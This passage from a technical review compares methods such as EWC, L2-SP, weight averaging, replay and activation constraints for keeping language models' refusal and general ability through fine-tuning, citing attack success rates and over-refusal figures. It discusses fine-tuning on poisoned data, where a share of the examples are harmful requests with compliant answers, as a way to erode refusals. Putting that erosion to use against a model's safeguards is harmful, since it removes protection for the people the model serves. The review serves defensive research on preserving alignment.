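The best evidence on L2-SP in language models comes from work on the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability during alignment training. In that work, the penalty pulls the model toward its weights from before alignment to protect its existing abilities, whereas an anchor for aligned behavior pulls the model toward its aligned weights.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, then applied a simple form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For each prompt, the model generated several answers, and they trained it further on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

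They compared several remedies at a range of strengths. These included L2-SP, a penalty on the absolute size of each weight change, early stopping, LoRA, and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs. All of them reduced the tax, but at a cost in reward. The best trade-off, against nearly every other method, came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = θ₀ + a(θ − θ₀)

Here a is a fraction between 0 and 1. Averaging and L2-SP both leave the model closer to its starting point, but averaging shortens the movement by the same proportion in every direction, while L2-SP shortens it most in directions where the new task's loss has little curvature. In the modified two-weight example, where the same weight matters most to both tasks, averaging with a = ½ gives exactly the same weights as EWC with λ = 1.

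Lin and colleagues instead propose that the two models rely on partly different features, so a model that combines them fails less often. As evidence, they found that averaging only the lower layers could improve both the reward and the benchmark scores. This could not happen in a quadratic model with each set of weights at its own optimum.

Averaging is also much easier to tune, because one training run is enough to try every value of a, while each new α or λ needs its own run. A developer who wants to protect an aligned checkpoint could average it with the fine-tuned model, and an anchor penalty should have to beat that simple baseline. Lin and colleagues did not test EWC, so their results do not show whether Fisher values would have closed the gap.

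### Weight distance as a predictor of forgetting

If Fisher values identify the weights that matter, a distance weighted by them should predict forgetting better than a plain one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several predictors on a small network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, in hundreds of runs with different methods and learning rates, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing:

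| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original to fine-tuned | 96% |
| Fisher-weighted squared distance | 58% |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 58% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

The Fisher-weighted distance did better than the sum of absolute changes but only as well as the largest singular value, which uses no information about the old task. The comparison left out the plain squared distance that L2-SP penalizes, so it does not show whether EWC or L2-SP uses the better measure.

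A weak predictor may still work well as a penalty. These runs had no anchor, so the caveat about Springer and colleagues' overlap score applies here too.

The 96% for KL divergence also comes from the small network, and the figure for language models was 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its language models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Output penalties may still work better than weight penalties, but the digit experiment probably overstates their advantage for language models.

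### Knowledge, instruction following and rated helpfulness

"General ability" covers several things that fine-tuning can damage separately. Factual knowledge is usually measured with question sets such as MMLU. Instruction following means doing what a prompt asks, and IFEval tests it with requests that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Rated helpfulness is the judgment of a person or another model on whether an answer is good. The language-model studies above covered them unevenly:

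| Study | Penalty | Knowledge | Instruction following | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arumae and colleagues | EWC | indirectly, through language tasks | no | no |
| Šliogeris and colleagues | EWC | yes | no | no |
| Wang and colleagues | EWC | no, only math and code | no | no |
| Lin and colleagues | L2-SP | partly, through school science | no | yes, as the new task |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | none | yes | yes | no |

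None of these studies tested instruction following under either penalty, and only Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness. Their model was partly learning to be helpful, and L2-SP limited that learning. The resulting drop in reward is not evidence that L2-SP would make an aligned model less helpful when a customer fine-tunes it, because the penalty should then protect the helpfulness the model already has.

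GPT-4 also rated some larger models, but only for a form of averaging that uses a different fraction for each of three groups of layers. This averaging raised Zephyr-7B-β's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. A second model's win rate hardly changed, from 11.3% to 11.5%. Moving a model partway back toward its earlier weights therefore does not necessarily make it less helpful.

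Knowledge scores are a poor substitute for the other two measures. A model can still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test after it has stopped obeying requests about length or format. A model can also know the answer but write it in a form that the grading program rejects. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for this second problem by comparing how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally, and found that the supervised models had changed in more than the format of their answers. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as in the original model, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56 and reinforcement learning 0.94, at similar accuracy on the new task.

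The choice of penalty may matter more for instruction following than for knowledge. Fisher values from MMLU answers measure sensitivity on academic questions, so EWC may barely constrain the weights that matter for long, well-organized answers. A developer can add ordinary instructions to the Fisher data, as in the recipe above, but has to anticipate each ability that needs protection. L2-SP doesn't use Fisher data, so it gives some protection even to abilities the developer didn't anticipate.

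## How well refusal survives fine-tuning under these penalties

Researchers who measured refusal have tended to test one penalty without the other. Alssum and colleagues tested EWC but not L2-SP, while Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested a uniform penalty but not EWC. They started from different models and scored answers differently, so their results do not allow a direct ranking of the penalties.

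### EWC after training on math, sentiment and code

Alssum and colleagues made their own aligned checkpoint by training the base LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned this checkpoint with rank-8 LoRA on 5,000 grade-school math problems, 5,000 movie-review sentences labeled by sentiment, or 10,000 Python coding tasks.

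The table compares plain fine-tuning with EWC and five other methods. MagMax merges models after training, LwF penalizes changes in the model's internal states, and the last three use stored safety examples during fine-tuning. Each cell gives the ASR, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, followed by the score on the new task:

| Method | Math | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8% | 6.2%, 95.4% | 46.4%, 20.7% |
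| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8% | 1.6%, 92.2% | 8.7%, 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0%, 22.8% | 2.2%, 90.4% | 9.3%, 14.6% |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4% | 2.1%, 94.5% | 4.3%, 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6% | 1.6%, 95.4% | 0.4%, 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5%, 22.0% | 0.7%, 94.4% | 0.5%, 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2%, 22.0% | 0.2%, 87.3% | 0.0%, 20.1% |

EWC lowered the ASR on every task, but by different amounts. After math training, the model gave about a third fewer harmful answers with EWC, and its math score dropped by one point. After code training, it gave four fifths fewer, but solved only 14 of 164 coding problems instead of 34. On sentiment, A-GEM matched EWC's ASR of 1.6% without losing any accuracy.

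These conditions should have suited EWC, because the aligned checkpoint came from supervised training and Alssum and colleagues had all the alignment data for the Fisher estimate. But they do not report λ, the Fisher estimator, or whether the penalty applied to the two LoRA factors or to their product. Each of these choices can change EWC's results substantially. Their tables also give a single figure for each setting, without error bars.

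Their checkpoint was probably more fragile than a commercial chat model. In *AsFT*, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta aligned, had an ASR of only 2.4% after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples. The new tasks and harmful prompts differed, but the gap between 2.4% and 66.0% suggests that training a base model on 10,000 safety examples aligns it only shallowly.

### Replay, poisoned data and over-refusal

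The three methods with the lowest ASRs had an advantage over EWC because they had access to safety examples throughout fine-tuning. They stored only 250 examples for math and sentiment and 500 for code. DER (dark experience replay) also stores the aligned model's raw output scores for those examples and penalizes squared changes in them, so it is an output penalty computed on alignment prompts. A-GEM checks whether the next update would raise the loss on the stored examples and, if so, removes the conflicting part of the update.

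Dark experience replay (DER) kept the attack success rate low even with very few stored examples. When the math data included harmful examples, the rate was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50.

LwF (learning without forgetting) is a closer match for EWC because neither uses safety examples during fine-tuning. LwF penalizes changes in the last hidden states (the internal values from which the model computes its output) on the customer's own data. It beat EWC on both measures for code. On math, its ASR was 2.7%, against 44.8% for EWC, but it lost 4.4 points of math score compared with EWC's 1.0. A larger λ for EWC might have narrowed the ASR gap.

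Alssum and colleagues then fine-tuned on datasets in which 10% of the examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. They left out EWC and tested only A-GEM, DER and LwF, which had shown better trade-offs. Plain fine-tuning gave ASRs of 76.7% to 86.9%, compared with 1.7% to 5.9% for DER. A-GEM's ASRs were 6.8% to 16.6%, higher than on harmless data, as one would expect when the new examples directly contradict the old ones. With 30% harmful examples in the math data, DER's ASR was still only 4.8%.

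LwF's reported ASR is the same on the poisoned data as on the harmless data for all three tasks, and two of the three task scores also match. This may be a copying error. At 20% harmful examples, LwF's ASR on math was 55.6%, so LwF may already fail at 10%.

The low ASRs under replay came with more over-refusal. After training on the poisoned data, Alssum and colleagues tested the models on three collections of harmless prompts that look harmful:

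| Method | Math | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

This test also excluded EWC, so EWC's ASR of 8.7% after code training could partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, or answers too garbled to be harmful. The sharp drop in coding ability makes garbled answers a real possibility.

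### A Fisher matrix from the new task

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) present AlignGuard-LoRA in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. The method splits each LoRA update into a part along the leading eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix and a remainder. It applies a Fisher-weighted penalty to the first part and a separate penalty to the remainder, and adds two terms that discourage overlap between them.

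They call the leading eigenvectors critical for alignment, but they define the Fisher matrix using gradients of the new task's loss. With this definition, the matrix would mainly hold back learning of the new task, and it would protect refusal only along directions that refusal and the new task share.

There may be some overlap between the directions that affect the new task and those that affect refusal. Das and colleagues report that movement along the leading eigenvectors lowered refusal on DriftCheck, their set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless one-line prompts. However, a direction that strongly affects the new task may affect most of the model's outputs, including refusals.

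Das and colleagues report that their method reduces alignment drift by up to 50%. After training on summarization, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 91.3% to 71.4% with ordinary LoRA but was 92.3% with the full method. They describe this result as a 50% reduction, although refusal did not fall at all with the full method.

The main ablation adds the method's components one at a time, but it measures accuracy on language tasks rather than refusal. For refusal, Das and colleagues say only that removing the Fisher penalty increased drift by about 17%, though elsewhere they say that removing any one component increased it by 8% to 15%. The Fisher penalty accounts for most of the benefit if the 17% means percentage points, but almost none of it if the 17% is a relative increase in a drift that was already tiny.

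One small table does compare uniform and Fisher weighting on refusal, though only for the penalty on the remainder:

| Weighting of the second penalty | Loss of refusal | Language-task score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.2% | 85.1 |
| Squared gradients | 9.1% | 85.7 |
| Diagonal Fisher | 7.4% | 86.3 |

Fisher weighting did better on both measures, so a stronger penalty alone would not explain its lead. But the method applied the Fisher-weighted penalty to the leading directions in all three rows, so the first row is not L2-SP. A 7.4% loss of refusal also conflicts with the 92.3% result. Das and colleagues describe their model as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 3, a size that Meta never released. These inconsistencies make the table weak evidence for EWC.

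### A guard model that stopped refusing

A guard model screens requests before they reach another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. Granite Guardian, a small model from IBM, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterward. When fine-tuned with their penalty, it refused 75%.

Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularization differs from EWC in two ways. It penalizes changes in the model's activations on a set of safety prompts, so it anchors behavior rather than parameters. Despite its name, it also doesn't use Fisher information in the usual sense. Hossain and colleagues find 32 directions in each chosen layer that help separate harmful from harmless prompts, then weight each direction by its average squared activation. This calculation uses no gradients, so a direction can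 get a large weight without affecting the output. Because the penalty squares these weights, a direction with activations of 10 counts 10,000 times as much as one with activations of 1.

The Granite Guardian result rests on only 20 prompts. The model refused 17 before fine-tuning, none after fine-tuning without the penalty, and 15 after fine-tuning with it. Refusing 15 of 20 is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 51% to 91%. Without the penalty, all 20 outputs were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and several measures of the model's internal structure fell to zero. This looks more like a broken model than one that lost only its refusal behavior, although a broken guard model offers no protection either.

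The keyword test for refusals also works poorly for guard models, some of which normally answer with a label such as "unsafe". By this test, LlamaGuard refused 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 15% after.

The results for WildGuard, the third model, are more informative. Hossain and colleagues tested it on four collections of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard as the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the ASR from 9.2% to 17.1%, while fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to 3.6%, so the penalty did more than preserve the original behavior. They did not compare the penalty with a uniform one on the same activations, so its weights may have contributed nothing.

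Zheng and colleagues applied EWC to the product BA of the LoRA matrices, so Hossain and colleagues' claim that EWC is incompatible with LoRA because LoRA freezes the original weights is too strong.

### Uniform pulls and weight averaging

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and a similar dataset called Dolly. They measured ASR by searching the answers for refusal phrases, and general quality with MT-Bench, on which another model grades answers from 1 to 10:

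| Method | Dolly: ASR, quality | Alpaca: ASR, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 16.0%, 4.46 | 18.5%, 4.98 |
| ℓ2 regularization | 14.4%, 3.81 | 18.5%, 4.13 |
| Tuned training settings | 4.6%, 4.89 | 8.1%, 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7%, 4.33 | 3.1%, 5.38 |
| A-GEM | 0.6%, 3.81 | 2.3%, 4.16 |

The second row is a bad result for L2-SP only if "ℓ2 regularization" here means L2-SP and not ordinary weight decay. Kim and colleagues list it among continual-learning methods, which suggests L2-SP. But the numbers fit weight decay better, because a pull toward the aligned checkpoint strong enough to change answer quality should also restore some refusals. If the penalty was L2-SP, it was probably badly tuned.

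The third row is a demanding baseline for any anchor penalty. Changing only the learning rate, batch size and similar settings removed 71% of the harmful answers after Dolly training and 56% after Alpaca. The dataset matters just as much. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the ASR was 0%, so there were no harmful answers for an anchor to prevent.

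Their own method keeps a running average of the weights during fine-tuning. After each step, it computes:

θ_avg ← m · θ_avg + (1 − m) · θ

The average starts at the aligned checkpoint, and m = 0.25 gave the best balance in Kim and colleagues' tests. They say the average retains the original model's safety, but the formula does little to preserve it, because the checkpoint's share of the average is 0.25 after one step, about 0.001 after five, and about one millionth after ten. If the program instead continues training from the average, each step shrinks by a quarter, which amounts to a lower learning rate. Neither version keeps pulling the weights toward θ₀.

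The formula therefore doesn't explain why the ASR fell so far. Even at m = 0.01, it fell from 16.0% to 10.2% on Dolly, although that setting should barely affect training. The code may not have matched the formula, or the runs may have differed in other settings.

A simpler experiment by the same group gives clearer support for staying near the checkpoint. After training, they averaged the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. When the two models counted equally, the attack success rate fell below 3% while general quality stayed fairly steady. The same method, which uses one mixing fraction for the whole model, also worked well against the alignment tax.

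Kim and colleagues also found that models farther from the original weights tended to have higher attack success rates. Adding random noise to the weights had a similar effect. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the noise removed the refusals, while general quality declined slowly. Distance alone can therefore predict some of the damage.

The best evidence for a nearly uniform pull may come from *AsFT*. The method takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned base version as the alignment direction, then penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to it. In a space with millions of dimensions, a typical update is almost entirely perpendicular to any one direction. The paper gives an average cosine of 0.00063 between the alignment direction and updates from harmful data. The square of that cosine is the share of an update's squared length that is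 left unpenalized, which is less than a millionth. If the method treats the alignment direction as a single vector, as these cosines suggest, its penalty is practically the same as L2-SP.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,000 training examples, the results were:

| Share of harmful examples | Plain fine-tuning: ASR, accuracy | *AsFT*: ASR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4%, 82.9% | 1.6%, 83.0% |
| 10% | 17.6%, 84.3% | 4.0%, 84.3% |
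| 20% | 46.8%, 83.8% | 6.0%, 82.8% |

This result is better than the quadratic model predicts for poisoned data, where a uniform pull should do worst, possibly because the new task was easy and needed only small weight changes, while overturning refusal needed larger ones. The six baselines did not include L2-SP, so the paper does not show whether exempting the alignment direction helped.

Peng and colleagues got much weaker results from the same method, *AsFT*. On sentiment data with 10% harmful examples, they measured an attack success rate of 39.9% with *AsFT* and 78.9% without a defense.

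### Lisa in different hands

Published scores for Lisa, which adds a proximal term to alternating training on alignment and customer data, vary even more. Two groups tested it on Llama-2-7B models with sentiment data that was 10% harmful:

| Tested by | Plain fine-tuning | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | 78.3% | 6.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | 78.9% | 63.9% |

Plain fine-tuning did almost identical damage in both tests, but Lisa removed more than nine tenths of it in Alssum and colleagues' test and less than a fifth in *AsFT*. With 10% harmful data in *AsFT* as well, the ASR was 16.8% with Lisa and 17.6% with plain fine-tuning. The alignment data may explain some of the difference. Alssum and colleagues gave Lisa safety examples from the same dataset that had produced the aligned checkpoint, which should make the alignment phases especially effective.

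Peng and colleagues also tested Lisa on harmless data with four models. It cut the average ASR across sentiment, news classification and math by 24% to 46%. Accuracy on the new tasks fell by 15 to 19 points for three models and by 3 points for the fourth. Most of Llama-2-7B's loss came from math, where accuracy was 34.3% with Lisa and 70.8% without it.

None of these scores isolates the effect of the proximal term, because Lisa also keeps training on alignment data. SafeInstr is a useful comparison because it only mixes safety examples into the customer's data. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, SafeInstr matched Lisa on sentiment, with an ASR of 6.4%, but did worse on math and code. In Peng and colleagues' tests, it had a lower average ASR than Lisa on all four models, but also lower accuracy. Safety examples may therefore account for much of Lisa's effect.

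### Joining weight and activation constraints

Because Peng and colleagues consider limits on weights alone insufficient, their method also constrains activations. For the weight constraint, they run the aligned model on harmful prompts that it refuses and collect the inputs x to one matrix in each layer. They then remove from each update ΔW the parts that would noticeably change the layer's output on those inputs, so that:

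ΔW · x ≈ 0

The constraint Peng and colleagues use is closely related to the K-FAC form of EWC. If we set K-FAC's gradient matrix G to the identity, its penalty is proportional to the average of ‖ΔW · x‖². Their constraint in effect applies a very large λ to the directions that matter most for this quantity and a λ of zero to the rest. Like K-FAC, it accounts for interactions within a layer.

For the activation constraint, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. During fine-tuning, they run the model on harmful prompts and penalize changes in the features linked to refusal. These are the average results on harmless sentiment, news and math data:

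| Model | Plain fine-tuning: ASR, accuracy | Both constraints: ASR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5%, 85.0% | 10.8%, 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0%, 87.2% | 9.8%, 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5%, 85.8% | 24.2%, 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2%, 90.7% | 10.1%, 91.6% |

Scores on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of other models, stayed within about two points of those from plain fine-tuning. This result is among the few pieces of evidence that a method of this kind can preserve refusal without making ordinary answers worse.

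The weight constraint alone gave lower ASRs than most of the rival methods, and the activation constraint alone beat *AsFT*. Using both gave the lowest ASR on every model. This does not show that weight constraints are inadequate in principle, because Peng and colleagues describe theirs for only one matrix per layer. Changes in the other matrices could still alter the activations, and the activation constraint may have helped only by limiting that effect.

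With half of the sentiment data harmful, the combination still had an ASR of 30.8%, compared with 82.0% for plain fine-tuning. In a separate test, its ASR reached 68% when the learning rate rose to 0.0001. The accuracy figures also call for some caution, because Llama-2-7B scored 70.8% on grade-school math after plain fine-tuning here, nearly three times the 24.8% that Alssum and colleagues measured. The use of a chat model instead of a base model is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

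Freezing the weights that seem most important for safety also tends to reduce the damage to refusal but does not reliably prevent it, because fine-tuning the remaining weights can still change how the model responds.

### Why EWC's results were mixed

The math result seems mostly due to a λ that was too small. EWC left the math score almost unchanged, at 23.8% against 24.8%, so λ could have been larger. If a stronger penalty had lowered the math score to DER's 22.0%, the ASR might have been far below 44.8%. A few more runs would have settled the question.

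A poorly chosen λ does not explain the code result as easily. If λ were simply too large, the penalty would keep the model near the aligned checkpoint, which should preserve refusal almost completely. But EWC reduced the coding score by more than half and still left an ASR of 8.7%. The checkpoint's own ASR was probably close to zero, since it had just trained on 5,000 refusals.

Poor Fisher values would produce this pattern, as swapping the values did in the two-weight example. Alssum and colleagues' checkpoint had been trained directly on refusals, so confident refusals may have produced very small Fisher values, especially with the empirical Fisher. If they estimated the values for a newly initialized LoRA adapter, all the values for one of its two factors would have been zero. A few extremely large values could also have made training unstable and damaged both coding and refusal.

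For harmless data, EWC's failures seem more likely to come from a poor choice of λ or bad Fisher values than from a basic limit of weight penalties that no tuning could overcome. Three results count against such a limit. *AsFT* kept the ASR low with what appears to be a nearly uniform penalty, averaging a model halfway back to its original weights restored most refusals, and Peng and colleagues' weight constraint worked fairly well without the activation constraint. DER's results are consistent with a limit, since it penalizes outputs on alignment prompts and did better than EWC on every task, but DER also had safety examples during fine-tuning. For poisoned data the question is more open, because Alssum and colleagues never ran EWC on it.
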